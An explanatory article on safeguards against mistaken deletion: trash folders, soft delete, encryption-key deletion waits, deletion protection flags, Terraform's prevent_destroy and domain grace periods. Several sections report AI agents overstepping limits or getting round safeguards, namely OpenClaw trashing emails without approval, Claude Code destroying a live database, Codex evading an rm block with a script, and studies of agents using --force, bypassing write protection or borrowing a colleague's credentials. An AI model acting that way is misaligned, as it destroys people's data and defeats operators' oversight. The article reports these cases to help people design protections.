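The open-source agent OpenClaw did use the trash. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the agent's software had to condense its record of the conversation to make room. The instruction to wait was lost in the process, and the agent began moving hundreds of emails to the trash and the archive. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

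Trashing or archiving an email doesn't destroy it, although the headlines and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describe Yue's emails as deleted. She was too late to prevent the deletions, but a trash like Gmail's would have given her 30 days to restore the messages. The main work would have been sorting the agent's deletions from her own, which is easier if the agent keeps a list of what it moved.

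The technology site KOCPC recommends blocking `rm` in an agent's settings and telling the agent to move unwanted files to a trash folder inside the project. This is worth doing, and it also lets the user see what the agent wanted to remove. But the agent can still delete files with a short Python script, empty the trash while tidying up, or overwrite a file with the wrong contents, which a trash folder doesn't protect against. A file store that keeps old versions under a separate account protects files much better, provided the agent doesn't have the password. Some cloud storage companies now build a recycle bin into the storage, as Tigris does for individual files and the containers that hold them.

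### What keeping deleted data costs

The best-known criticism of soft delete comes from Brandur Leach, a software engineer who has worked at Heroku and Stripe. In a July 2022 essay, quoted in Changelog's *Soft deletion probably isn't worth it*, Leach objects that every query needs the condition `deleted_at IS NULL`. A developer who forgets it may show people deleted data. Libraries can add the condition automatically, but developers then have to switch it off whenever they want the deleted records.

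Ruby Weekly's *The Day Soft Deletes Caused Chaos* describes one such mistake at a ticketing company. A developer introduced soft deletes in a change that looked harmless, and the system then let unlimited buyers purchase the same concert seats. The developer concluded that no live system should use soft deletes. One accident doesn't justify that conclusion, but it does show that a forgotten condition can do immediate harm with some kinds of data, such as seats.

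Soft delete also interferes with uniqueness rules. Suppose a shop allows only one account per email address, and Ana signs up again after deleting her account. The database rejects the new account because the old row still contains her address. The developer can apply the rule only to current accounts, but then nobody can restore the old account without first resolving the conflict with the new one. thoughtbot's *The hard truth about soft deletion* lists both problems and suggests that regular backups or a clearer screen design may work better. *Auditing deletes with Ecto* (2025) adds that restoring gets harder with time, because something new may have taken the old name and related records may be permanently gone.

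Storing deleted data is a smaller problem for most services but a large one for systems with many temporary files. A system that creates a terabyte of files every day and deletes each after one day normally holds about a terabyte. If it keeps deleted files for another 30 days, it holds about 31 terabytes. Google advises against long lazy-deletion periods in such systems.

### Does anyone undelete?

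Leach's last argument is that people hardly ever use soft delete to restore anything. Three of Leach's employers had it, and as far as Leach knew, nobody at any of them had restored anything with it in more than ten years.

This is one engineer's recollection, and it concerns records in company databases rather than trash folders that users can open themselves. Google, by contrast, says that supporting its main apps would be unmanageable without soft deletion. Even before its 2022 outage, Atlassian regularly used backups to restore individual customers who had deleted their own data. This partly supports Leach, since backups were good enough for a few customers at a time, but they were much too slow for the 775 affected by the outage.

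Rare use also isn't a strong argument against a safeguard. A company that needs to undelete data only once in ten years might still be glad it could, if the alternative was two weeks of downtime. But Leach suggests a good way to get the same protection with fewer bugs.

Brandur Leach's follow-up, *deleted_record_insert*, describes a separate table for deleted records. When someone deletes a row from a covered table, the database automatically copies it there, along with the time and the name of the original table. The row no longer exists in the original table, so ordinary queries need no extra condition and uniqueness rules work normally. Leach reports no problems after several months and believes the change prevented dozens of bugs. Willison (2022), in a summary of the original essay, notes that the separate table also makes it easy to purge records after a set period.

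The copying happens inside the database, so it also covers a plain `DELETE` from an administrator or an agent, which the `deleted_at` method does not. Restoring takes more work, because someone has to put back the row and any related rows by hand. Leach did not intend the table for routine undeletion. The table also does not protect against a command that removes the whole database, since the saved records disappear too. For most business records, this seems a better choice than a mark on every row, though a trash folder that customers use every day still needs a restore button.

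### The duty to erase

Privacy law limits how long a company can keep deleted data. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many circumstances require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay". The organisation must tell them within a month what it has done, though it can extend this deadline by two months for complex requests. Marking a row as deleted doesn't satisfy the request, because a hidden row with someone's name and address is still personal data. A 30-day grace period may be defensible, but a 60-day one is harder to justify once someone has formally asked for erasure.

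Erasing everything is difficult even for a company that wants to. *Data retention in a distributed system*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that deletion jobs can fail without leaving enough information to find the fault. Replacing someone's old phone number in an address book also counts as deleting it, so the company has to remove the old number from its other copies of the data.

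The duty to erase data also means that companies need a way to bypass soft delete. Atlassian kept its permanent-delete mode for compliance, and Google Music's faulty program existed to honour users' deletions promptly, so neither company could have just removed the function. But Atlassian used the same script for legal erasure and routine maintenance, and these can be separated. A tool for legal erasure could accept only requests with a recorded legal reason, block deletion of hundreds of sites at once, and disable the data for a week before destroying them. The week would leave time to notice a mistake and still meet a one-month deadline.

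## Scheduled deletion of encryption keys

A company can erase data without touching the files by destroying the only key that decrypts them. Google calls this crypto-shredding. It also erases copies that a deletion job might miss, which makes it useful for legal erasure but very damaging when done by mistake.

### One key, many files

Cloud services usually encrypt data with two layers of keys. Elastic Block Store (EBS), Amazon's service for virtual disks, or volumes, uses a separate data key for each encrypted volume. Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS) encrypts that data key under a master key, called a KMS key, and EBS stores the encrypted data key with the volume. When a customer attaches the volume to a server, KMS decrypts the data key so that the server can read the disk.

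One KMS key can protect the data keys of thousands of volumes. Destroying it leaves every file in place, but nobody can decrypt the data keys needed to read them. Snapshots (saved copies of a volume) that depend on the same key also become unreadable, so a backup helps only if the company encrypted it under a different key or not at all.

Customers usually can't make a replacement for a deleted key, even if they supplied their own key material (the secret value inside the key) and kept a copy. When an ordinary symmetric key encrypts data, AWS binds the ciphertext to that particular KMS key, so a new KMS key with the same material can't decrypt it.

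AWS also can't tell in advance how much data would become unrecoverable if a key were deleted. KMS returns each encrypted data key to the service or program that requested it, without keeping a copy or a count. The customer may then store the data anywhere, and a single request to KMS could concern a test file or a ten-year archive.

Logs provide some evidence of whether a key is still needed. AWS's standard event history covers 90 days, and since 23 April 2026 AWS has also recorded, in most of its regions, when each key was last used. But a key unused for months may still be the only way to read a company's disaster-recovery backups.

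### How AWS deletes a key

Because of these risks, AWS makes every customer wait before it destroys a KMS key:

1. An administrator schedules the deletion and chooses a wait of 7 to 30 days. If they don't choose, the wait is 30 days.
2. The key's state changes to "pending deletion", and requests to encrypt or decrypt with it fail.
3. If someone cancels during the wait, the key's state becomes "disabled". Someone must then enable it before programs can use it again.
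4. If nobody cancels, AWS destroys the key and its metadata when the wait ends.

The wait can last up to 24 hours longer than the administrator requested. In an example in AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, a customer requests a seven-day wait shortly after midnight on 10 December 2016, and AWS sets the deletion for midnight at the start of 18 December, almost eight days later. It is safer to plan around the requested period, since the extra hours aren't guaranteed.

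AWS can email a customer when a program tries to use a key that is pending deletion, but the customer has to set this up. AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* explains how to set an alarm that goes off when the resulting error message appears in the logs. The email doesn't name the key, so the recipient has to look it up in the logs. AWS sends an email only when the alarm changes state, so if one program is failing constantly, a second program's failure might not produce another email.

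### Why the key stops working at once

Programs that need a key scheduled for deletion fail while someone can still cancel the deletion, so people other than the one who made the mistake can notice it. If the payroll program needs the key, it will fail the next time it runs, and the payroll staff will complain, even if they know nothing about KMS.

The drawback is an immediate outage, and cancelling the deletion does not always end it. An Amazon-hosted database that has lost its key enters an "inaccessible" state. According to AWS, the owner then has to cancel the deletion, make sure the key is enabled, and restart the database.

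Some of the damage can become harder to repair long before the key's waiting period ends. AWS's *DynamoDB encryption at rest* describes how this happens in DynamoDB, another Amazon database service. When a table's key becomes inaccessible, the table does too, and DynamoDB emails the customer. If the table has copies in several regions, DynamoDB stops synchronising the affected copy after 20 hours. After seven days without the key, DynamoDB archives the table and makes a backup, which the customer can restore only to a new table. A customer who cancels the deletion on day 10 of a 30-day wait therefore keeps the data but has to rebuild the table.

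Both AWS and Google advise customers to disable a key themselves before scheduling its deletion. Disabling the key causes the same failures but has no deadline, so the test can last as long as necessary. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* gives the example of a key used in a quarterly process, which should stay disabled until that process has run successfully. For any key that might protect important data, this is safer than relying on the deletion wait alone. It still causes an outage if the key is in use, so it makes sense to do it when the people who can re-enable the key are at work.

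### Servers that keep a decrypted key

A program can depend on a KMS key for months without using it. When a customer attaches an encrypted EBS volume to a server, the server's hardware keeps the decrypted data key while the volume is attached. The hardware reads and writes the disk with that data key, so it no longer needs KMS.

Disabling the KMS key therefore has no immediate effect on the volume. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that if someone detaches the volume, attaching it again fails because KMS will not decrypt the data key. The customer can still make the KMS key usable if it is only disabled or pending deletion, but once AWS has destroyed it, the volume's data are lost.

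AWS says that a busy volume can run for months or years without any KMS activity. During the waiting period, such a volume causes no failures and sets off no alarm, and its key looks unused in AWS's last-use records. AWS advises checking for volumes and snapshots that depend on a key before deleting it, regardless of when the key was last used. After the key is deleted, the server can still read the volume while it remains attached, so the owner can copy the files to a new volume encrypted under another key.

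Suppose that at 10:00 UTC on Monday, 5 October 2026, an engineer schedules a key for deletion. A report that reads encrypted records on the last day of each month still depends on the key, and so does a volume that has been attached to a server since June. The server is due to restart on 20 November. The table shows what happens with the shortest and longest waits if the engineer has set up the alarm.

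| Date | With a 7-day wait | With a 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | The key stops working, but nothing fails | The same |
| 12 October, 10:00 | The wait ends, and AWS destroys the key within about a day | The key is still pending |
| 31 October | The report fails without setting off the alarm, and its records are lost | The report fails and sets off the alarm |
| 2 November | Staff find that the report failed, but nobody can recover its records | The engineer cancels the deletion, enables the key and reruns the report |
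| 20 November | The server restarts and cannot open the volume | The server restarts and opens the volume normally |

With the 7-day wait, AWS has already destroyed the key, so the alarm, which responds only to attempts to use a key pending deletion, doesn't go off. With the 30-day wait, the engineer gets an email on Saturday 31 October and reads it on Monday, two days before the wait would have ended. Because the report failed, the volume is saved too, although nothing had drawn attention to it. Without the report, nothing would have failed before the 30-day wait ended on 4 November, and the company would have found out about the volume on 20 November.

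### Public keys outside AWS

Some KMS keys are pairs, in which a public key encrypts messages and a private key decrypts them. A clinic might give its public key to outside laboratories that send it test results. After downloading the key once, the laboratories can encrypt results on their own computers without contacting AWS.

If the clinic schedules the key pair for deletion, AWS disables the private key and blocks further downloads of the public key, but the laboratories can keep encrypting results with the copies they already have. They get no notice of the scheduled deletion, and AWS's alarm can't detect this encryption because it only monitors requests made to KMS. Unless the clinic cancels the deletion, nobody will ever be able to decrypt those results, including any the laboratories encrypt after AWS has destroyed the private key.

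How soon the clinic finds out depends on how often it reads its messages. If staff decrypt results every morning, the first attempt will fail and set off the alarm, but if the messages go straight into an archive, nobody may try to open one until the waiting period ends. AWS recommends searching the logs for downloads of the public key and checking that nobody still uses it. A clinic that supplied its own key material and kept a copy can recover even after the deletion, because the binding that prevents this for symmetric keys doesn't apply to key pairs.

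### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure use similar delays, but they differ in who sets the length and whether anyone can cut it short.

| Service | Default wait | Possible range | Who chooses the length | Can anyone destroy the item sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | 30 days | 7 to 30 days | Whoever schedules the deletion | No, with an exception for imported key material |
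| Google Cloud KMS | 30 days | 24 hours to 120 days | Whoever creates the key | No |
| Azure Key Vault | 90 days | 7 to 90 days | Whoever creates the vault | Yes, unless purge protection is on |
| AWS Secrets Manager | 30 days | 7 to 30 days | Whoever deletes the secret | Yes, with a "force" option |

In Google Cloud KMS, a key consists of one or more versions, and customers destroy versions rather than whole keys. As with AWS, a version stops working as soon as someone schedules its destruction, and restoring it leaves it disabled. Google Cloud's *Key version states* adds that customers can't change the waiting period after creating the key, and that keys reserved for imported material can be set to have no waiting period.

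Fixing the waiting period in advance prevents someone in a hurry to delete a key from choosing a shorter wait when they are most likely to be wrong about deleting it. But the key's creator has to guess how important the key will become. A developer might choose 24 hours for a test key that later protects customer data.

Google's documentation gives conflicting figures for how long a customer has to restore a key. The page on destroying keys gives a default of 30 days, but comments in its sample code give 24 hours. A customer or an AI agent should look up the key's actual destruction date instead of relying on either figure. The key material may remain in Google's systems for up to 45 days after that date, but customers can't recover it, so the destruction date is the commit point for them.

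Azure Key Vault stores keys, passwords and certificates in vaults. Deleting a key makes it inaccessible but leaves it recoverable for 90 days by default. Microsoft turned on this feature, called soft delete, for all vaults in February 2025 and no longer lets customers turn it off, according to Tenable's *8.3.5 Ensure 'Purge protection' is set to 'Enabled'*.

Soft delete alone doesn't guarantee the 90 days, because a user with permission to purge can destroy a deleted key immediately. This permission is separate from the permission to delete, so a company can give them to different people. Microsoft offers purge protection, which blocks purging until the retention period ends but is off by default. Once a customer turns it on, nobody, including Microsoft, can turn it off or override it, according to *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection*. This is the strongest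 protection of the three, and it is worth turning on for a company that encrypts important data with Azure keys.

With purge protection, the name of a deleted vault can't be reused until the retention period ends. A company that has promised to erase someone's data within a month also can't do so by destroying a key with a 90-day wait. Recovering a vault doesn't restore the role assignments that determine who may use it, so the customer has to create them again.

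### Deleting a secret without a wait

AWS Secrets Manager stores passwords and other credentials for programs. A deleted secret is normally recoverable for 7 to 30 days, and programs can't read it during that time. But the delete command's `ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery` option skips the wait. AWS (2018) introduced it so that automated jobs could delete a secret and create it again without waiting.

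The option is reasonable for most passwords, because an administrator can usually set a new one. It is much more dangerous if the secret is an encryption key or the only password to an encrypted archive. Secrets Manager cannot detect which kind of secret it is deleting.

The option can also hide mistakes. According to AWS's *DeleteSecret*, forcing the deletion of a secret that doesn't exist produces no "not found" error. A script that misspells the secret's name could therefore report success while the real secret remains in place. That is harmless if the script was only tidying up, but not if it was supposed to remove a stolen password.

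### Limits on short waits

In AWS KMS, anyone with permission to schedule a deletion can choose the seven-day minimum. A company can prevent this with a condition in its access policies. The following statement rejects any wait of 29 days or less, so that only 30 remains:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Action": "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion",
  "Condition": {
    "NumericLessThanEquals": {
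      "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletionPendingWindowInDays": "29"
    }
  }
}
```

Without such a condition, someone can also shorten a wait that has already begun. AWS doesn't accept a new schedule for a pending key, but they can cancel the deletion and schedule it again with a seven-day wait. If 25 days were left, this would shorten the wait by 18 days.

Another condition blocks people from deleting or disabling a key that has been used recently. AWS's example uses a limit of 90 days. This would stop an administrator who picked the wrong key from a list, if that key was in regular use. It wouldn't protect the key of a volume that has been attached for six months. Because the condition also blocks disabling, a company that discovers an intruder using a key would have to change the policy before it could disable it.

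Google Cloud lets an organisation set a minimum wait of 7 to 120 days before new keys are destroyed. Existing keys keep the wait they were created with. Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* also describes a rule that someone must disable a key before anyone can schedule its destruction. If the organisation gives the permissions for these two steps to different people, no single person or program can destroy a key.

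### What someone with full rights can still do

These policies protect much less against someone who can rewrite them. In AWS, an administrator with full rights can remove the condition, choose a seven-day wait and schedule every key the company manages for deletion. Every program that needs those keys would fail the next time it tried to use one. The administrator could also delete the alarm and, because key policies remain editable during the wait, remove colleagues' permission to cancel the deletions.

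The seven days are still valuable, because an outage on that scale would be hard to miss. The company would have a week to revoke the intruder's access, recover control of the keys and cancel the deletions. It would not have that week if the intruder deleted the volumes directly, because the delay applies only to the keys.

Customers who import their own key material into AWS KMS can delete it immediately, even while the KMS key is pending deletion. They can normally reverse this by importing the same material again. But if they have lost the original, an intruder or a faulty script can make the data permanently unreadable in one step, with no waiting period.

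An AI agent that cleans up unused cloud resources could make the same mistakes without bad intent. According to AWS's *Schedule key deletion*, the AWS website shows when each selected key was last used and asks the user to confirm that the keys will stop working immediately. An agent using the command line can schedule the deletion with a single command, without seeing this information or having to confirm. If the agent runs every night, it may also reschedule a key's deletion after a person has cancelled it. Letting the agent disable keys but not delete them is safer, though disabling a key can still cause an outage.

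AWS has published a design in which a program detects scheduled key deletions and cancels them automatically. Keys then survive the waiting period by default and are deleted only if someone deliberately switches off the program. But cancelling a deletion leaves the key disabled, so unless the program also enables it, whatever depends on the key will stay down until someone does.

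## Deletion protection flags

AWS makes customers wait at least a week before it destroys an encryption key, but it starts deleting a database as soon as it accepts the command. If the database's deletion protection flag is on, AWS refuses the command.

### One more command

AWS introduced its deletion protection flag in September 2018 for its Relational Database Service (RDS), which runs databases for customers. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), the flag applies to deletions made through the website, the command line and the API. The delay that an agent bypassed when it deleted PocketOS's database in 2026 did not apply to all three.

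Deleting a protected database called `shop-db` takes one command more than usual:

```
# Fails while deletion protection is on
aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier shop-db --skip-final-snapshot

# Turns the flag off
aws rds modify-db-instance --db-instance-identifier shop-db --no-deletion-protection

# The same delete command now works
aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier shop-db --skip-final-snapshot
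```

The flag adds a step before deletion but no waiting period. Turning it off causes no outage, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, so colleagues get no sign that a deletion may follow.

The flag is on by default for databases that customers create on the AWS website, but scripts that create databases have to turn it on explicitly. This is unfortunate, because scripts can easily delete those databases too.

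The flag protects the database server but not the data inside it. Anyone with the database password can still delete every table. The AI Incident Database describes how an agent running Claude Opus 5 did this to a live database hosted by Supabase. The agent was repairing the database's structure with Prisma, a tool for managing databases. One of Prisma's commands needs a disposable "shadow" database, and the agent gave it the address of the live one. Prisma dropped all 22 tables, though the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. A deletion protection flag would not have prevented this, because nobody tried to delete the server.

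### Who can remove the protection

In RDS, anyone with permission to change a database's settings can turn off its deletion protection flag. An agent that manages databases often needs that permission for routine work, such as adding storage.

Removing an Azure resource lock requires a different permission from deleting the resource. According to Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure*, a `CanNotDelete` lock stops everyone from deleting a resource, whatever their other permissions. Only people or programs with rights over locks can remove it, such as those with the "Owner" or "User Access Administrator" role. A company can therefore let an agent delete databases but not remove locks. The agent can clean up old test databases but can't delete the locked ones.

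Azure's locks cover only commands that go through its management system, so other commands can bypass them. For example, Azure has two commands for deleting a file share, a shared folder in its online storage. One goes through the management system and fails if the storage account is locked, but the other goes directly to the storage service and succeeds despite the lock.

The locks can also interfere with normal work. A read-only lock on a group of resources stops people from starting or restarting the virtual machines in it. A delete lock on the group that Azure's backup service uses makes backups fail, because the service can no longer clear out old ones. An administrator who adds a lock to protect data could end up without recent backups, so it is worth checking that backups still run afterwards.

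AWS Backup stores backups in "vaults" and offers a vault lock that eventually nobody can remove, much like purge protection for Azure keys. According to AWS, Vault Lock has two modes. In governance mode, users with sufficient permissions can remove the lock. In compliance mode, they can remove it only during a "grace time" of at least three days. After that, neither users nor AWS can delete a backup before its retention period ends.

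Here the grace period protects customers from a mistake in setting the lock, rather than from a mistaken deletion. If nobody removes the lock before the period ends, it becomes permanent. A customer with a backup whose retention is set to "Always" will then have to keep it, and pay for it, indefinitely. The lock blocks deletion of backups from the start, but during the grace period an intruder or an agent with enough rights can remove the lock and then delete them.

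On the command line, an administrator chooses compliance mode by setting the number of days during which the lock can still be changed. If the administrator omits this setting, the command creates a governance lock instead and reports no error. A company that wants a permanent lock should check which kind its script created.

AWS suspends a closed account for 90 days and then deletes its backups, even those under a permanent lock.

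| Protection | What it blocks | Who can remove it | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS deletion protection | Deleting the database server | Anyone who can change the database's settings | Deleting the tables inside |
| Azure `CanNotDelete` lock | Deleting the resource through Azure's management system | Anyone with rights over locks | Deleting the data inside |
| Vault Lock, governance mode | Deleting backups early | Users with sufficient permissions | Removing the lock and then deleting the backups |
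| Vault Lock, compliance mode | Deleting backups early | Nobody, once the grace time ends | Closing the account and leaving it closed for 90 days |

### Terraform's `prevent_destroy`

Many companies create their databases and servers with Terraform, a HashiCorp program that builds the infrastructure a user describes in a configuration file. It records the real resources it manages in a state file. `terraform plan` compares the two files and lists the changes needed, `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes all the resources recorded in the state file.

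Terraform creates a database that is in the configuration but not in the state file, and destroys one that is in the state file but not in the configuration. A missing state file therefore leads to duplicates, and the wrong state file can lead Terraform to delete the wrong infrastructure.

Terraform has its own protection, called `prevent_destroy`. A configuration can use it together with the AWS flag:

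```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "courses" {
  # Size, password and other settings go here

  deletion_protection = true   # AWS enforces this

  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true     # Only Terraform enforces this
  }
}
```

With `prevent_destroy` on, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy the database, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*. This blocks `terraform destroy`, as well as edits that would replace the database. Terraform can't change some settings on an existing resource, so it destroys the resource and creates a new one. Without the flag, someone who thinks they are only editing a setting could replace a full database with an empty one.

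The protection disappears if someone removes the whole `resource` block. Terraform doesn't save the `prevent_destroy` rule in its state file, so the next `terraform apply` destroys the database because it is no longer in the configuration. HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle* warns that commenting out the block has the same effect. An agent that tidies up a configuration could easily delete a block that looks unused. Terraform can stop managing a database without destroying it, but only if the user explicitly asks for that.

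The AWS flag would still protect the database in this case, because AWS stores the flag with the database rather than in the Terraform file. Confluent, a company that hosts systems for passing data between programs, has a similar flag and recommends using it alongside `prevent_destroy`. Confluent enforces its flag on every interface, whereas `prevent_destroy` applies only to the Terraform configuration that contains it.

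### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026 he lost the site's course platform while working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He describes the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform, although Claude advised him to keep the two separate. The deletion happened in several steps:

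1. Grigorev had a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform found no record of any existing infrastructure and began to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
2. He asked Claude to find and delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command line.
3. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of his Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed Claude to it. Claude unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the older one. Grigorev didn't notice that the state file now described the live course platform.
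4. Claude suggested that `terraform destroy` would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one at a time. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it go ahead.
5. Terraform destroyed the platform's database, network, servers and load balancers.

In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he had told Claude not to touch the live system and to show him a list before deleting anything. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips its permission prompts. He blames himself rather than Claude because he saw and accepted the `terraform destroy` proposal.

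The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev expected to restore it from one of AWS's nightly 2 a.m. snapshots, but they had disappeared along with the database. At about midnight he paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill. Support staff replied within about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. AWS made it available to him about 24 hours after the deletion. In the restored database, one table of students' answers had 1,943,200 rows.

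Grigorev's recovery was fortunate but not unique. AWS tells customers who delete a database by mistake to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". This resembles a grace period, except that customers can't cancel the deletion without AWS's help, and AWS doesn't guarantee recovery. AWS also warns that customers can't recover automated backups they chose not to keep, so relying on this kind of recovery is unsafe.

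### Which safeguards would have stopped it

Grigorev turned on both AWS's deletion protection and `prevent_destroy` after the accident. Either would have stopped this `terraform destroy` from deleting the database. With AWS's flag, the automated snapshots would have survived too, because AWS removed them only when it deleted the database. Terraform might still have destroyed other parts of the platform, but Grigorev rebuilt those fairly quickly.

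`prevent_destroy` would probably have worked better in this case. It rejects the whole plan before Terraform destroys anything, so the platform would have stayed online. But it only works if the configuration file still contains the database's block, and unpacking an old archive can change that file too.

He also moved the state file to Amazon's online storage, so that every computer uses the same one. This would have prevented the accident at the first step, because Terraform would have detected the existing infrastructure and created no duplicates to clean up. He no longer lets agents run Terraform, and now reads each plan and runs the commands himself. A plan for this `terraform destroy` would have listed the live database, but to notice it he would have had to read the plan more carefully than he read Claude's proposal.

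His new backups would not have stopped the deletion, but they would have shortened the outage. They are stored separately from the database, and every night a program restores the latest one to a new database and runs a simple query to check that it works.

### Would an agent turn off the flag?

All of this assumes that Claude would have stopped when the delete command failed. An agent with permission to turn off the flag might have turned it off and tried again. Grigorev concedes that someone can remove both protections from the command line, but argues that they add friction and prevent accidents. In the interview, he repeats a story from social media in which a user had blocked `rm -rf`, so OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a Python script that deleted the files instead.

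Error messages can make this more likely. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma, argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that agents follow whatever route leads to a successful command, and that many tools print instructions for getting past a warning. One message reads "Use --force to run this command without user interaction." According to Madden, this is how an agent asked to change one field ended up dropping 87 tables. The project's settings pointed to the live database, and the tool didn't check. Prisma has a product to sell, but older versions of its software suggested resetting the database when there was a problem, so Madden is partly describing the company's own mistake.

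Deletion protection flags produce similar messages. Anyone who tries to delete a protected cluster at Confluent gets an error with an instruction to disable deletion protection first. A person may take this as a reason to check the cluster's name, but an agent may treat it as the next step and disable the protection.

There are other documented cases of agents skipping safeguards:

- Anthropic's internal log of agent mistakes includes one in which a check failed before a new version of some software went live. The agent tried again with an option that skipped the check, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.
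- In a test described in *No Attack Required* (2026), an agent deleted a document with `--force`, which suppressed the request for confirmation. Its instructions reserved that option for automated scripts, and the agent decided that the rule about asking first didn't apply because it was working autonomously.
- Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, gave three models a programming task that required changing a write-protected file. The models sometimes got around the protection. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3 did not.

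These cases show that agents sometimes bypass a safeguard, but not that they always will. *InfraBench* (2026) examined agents that set up and repair servers. Its reviewers flagged 27 of 16,511 commands as risky, and only two of those bypassed a security or permission control. Most of the commands probably didn't run into any protection, so this low rate is weak evidence of what an agent does after a delete command fails. The reviewers may also have missed some cases.

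*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) offers a more relevant test. It put agents in situations where they might cross a boundary, for example by using a forbidden route after a server refused a request. In 90 steps with a gate in place, agents tried to cross only five times, and all five attempts came from one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The numbers are too small to compare agents reliably, but they suggest that many agents would stop at a failed command.

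The flag is therefore useful even when the agent could remove it. Grigorev's accident happened because neither he nor Claude realised that the command would delete the live database. If the command had failed with an error naming that database, Claude would have had a good reason to stop, since Grigorev had told it to leave the live system alone.

### Separate permissions

The best reply to the objection is to give the agent an account that cannot complete the deletion. In AWS, an administrator can attach a policy like this to the agent's account:

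```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
    "rds:DeleteDBCluster",
    "rds:DeleteDBSnapshot",
    "rds:DeleteDBInstanceAutomatedBackup"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

The agent can still turn off a database's flag by changing its settings, but the delete command will fail anyway. This also makes alerts more useful. Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* (2024) describes a rule that warns a company's security staff when someone turns off the flag. The warning would come too late if the same account could delete the database a second later, but because it can't, the staff have time to find out what happened and turn the flag back on.

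Dhuri's results support this approach. The gate was a separate program that the agents couldn't change, and it blocked all 11 forbidden requests they made in those five attempts. Without a gate, such requests reached the test server in 7 of 45 runs. Dhuri also tested a file of written rules and concluded that it worked as advice rather than as a control. However, because of a set-up mistake, Dhuri couldn't measure how the rules affected agents without a gate.

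An administrator needs to close some gaps in the policy. The agent must not be able to edit its own permissions. If it can change a database's settings, it can also turn off automated backups, which deletes the existing ones, so important backups should be in a locked vault or a separate account. The policy also doesn't stop the agent from dropping tables, so the agent needs a database login that lacks permission to do so.

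Agents may also find someone else's credentials. In another of Lim and Neo's tests, the agent's own login failed while a colleague's working login was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. An administrator's password should therefore not be on any computer the agent can read.

Asking a person to approve each risky command is a weaker safeguard than a deletion protection flag. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, though they may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. An automated check, now the default for most individual users and small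 teams, blocked 89% of the same commands. But a check that misses about one dangerous command in ten isn't enough to protect a company's only database, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Prowler, a tool that checks cloud accounts for security problems, recommends requiring formal approval to turn off deletion protection. Approval works better when requests are rare, and few companies delete a live database more than a few times a year, so the approver has time to review each request properly.

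Companies can add protection by keeping live systems in a separate AWS account that the agent cannot access. Grigorev told Rootly that he would do this if he had a team for each service, but considers it too much work for one person. He relies on the two protections, along with a separate Terraform project for the new site and backups that `terraform destroy` cannot reach.

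## Grace periods for domain names

A business that loses its domain name can lose its website and email, and a stranger can then register the name. Registries therefore wait several weeks before they release an expired name. They also let sellers cancel a new registration within five days for a full refund, and in the 2000s a few companies used this right to try out millions of names for free.

### The registry and its grace periods

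Each domain ending, such as .com or .org, has a registry, a central database of all names with that ending. Customers register names through a registrar, a company that sells registrations and sends commands to the registry. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system, sets rules for registry operators and registrars through its contracts with them.

Registrars send commands to registries using the Extensible Provisioning Protocol. *Domain Registry Grace Period Mapping for the Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP)* (Hollenbeck, 2004), also known as RFC 3915, defines the protocol's grace periods. Four of them follow a new registration, a renewal, an automatic renewal or a transfer to another registrar. If the registrar deletes the name during one of these periods, the registry refunds its charge. The redemption period follows a deletion and lets the registrar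 restore the name.

RFC 3915 leaves the lengths to each registry. For most of the large international endings, they are:

| Period | When it starts | Length | What the registrar can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add grace period | The registrar registers a new name | 5 days | Cancel the registration for a refund |
| Redemption period | The registrar deletes a name | 30 days | Restore the name |
| Pending delete | The redemption period ends | 5 days | Nothing |

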